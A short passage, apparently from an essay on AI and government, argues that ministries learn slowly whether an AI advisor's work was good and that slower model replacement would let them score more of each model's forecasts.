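The developers' experience applies only partly to governments, because researchers usually find out much sooner than ministers whether delegated work was any good. The planning that OpenAI's researchers still do themselves is more like ministers' work than most of the tasks the researchers delegate.

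Slower AI development could help the government judge its advisor, though it would not extend the deadline in the twelve-hour case. Suppose a ministry can score five of its advisor's forecasts a month. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the ministry can score at most 20 forecasts from each model, compared with 100 if the developer replaces it every 20 months.
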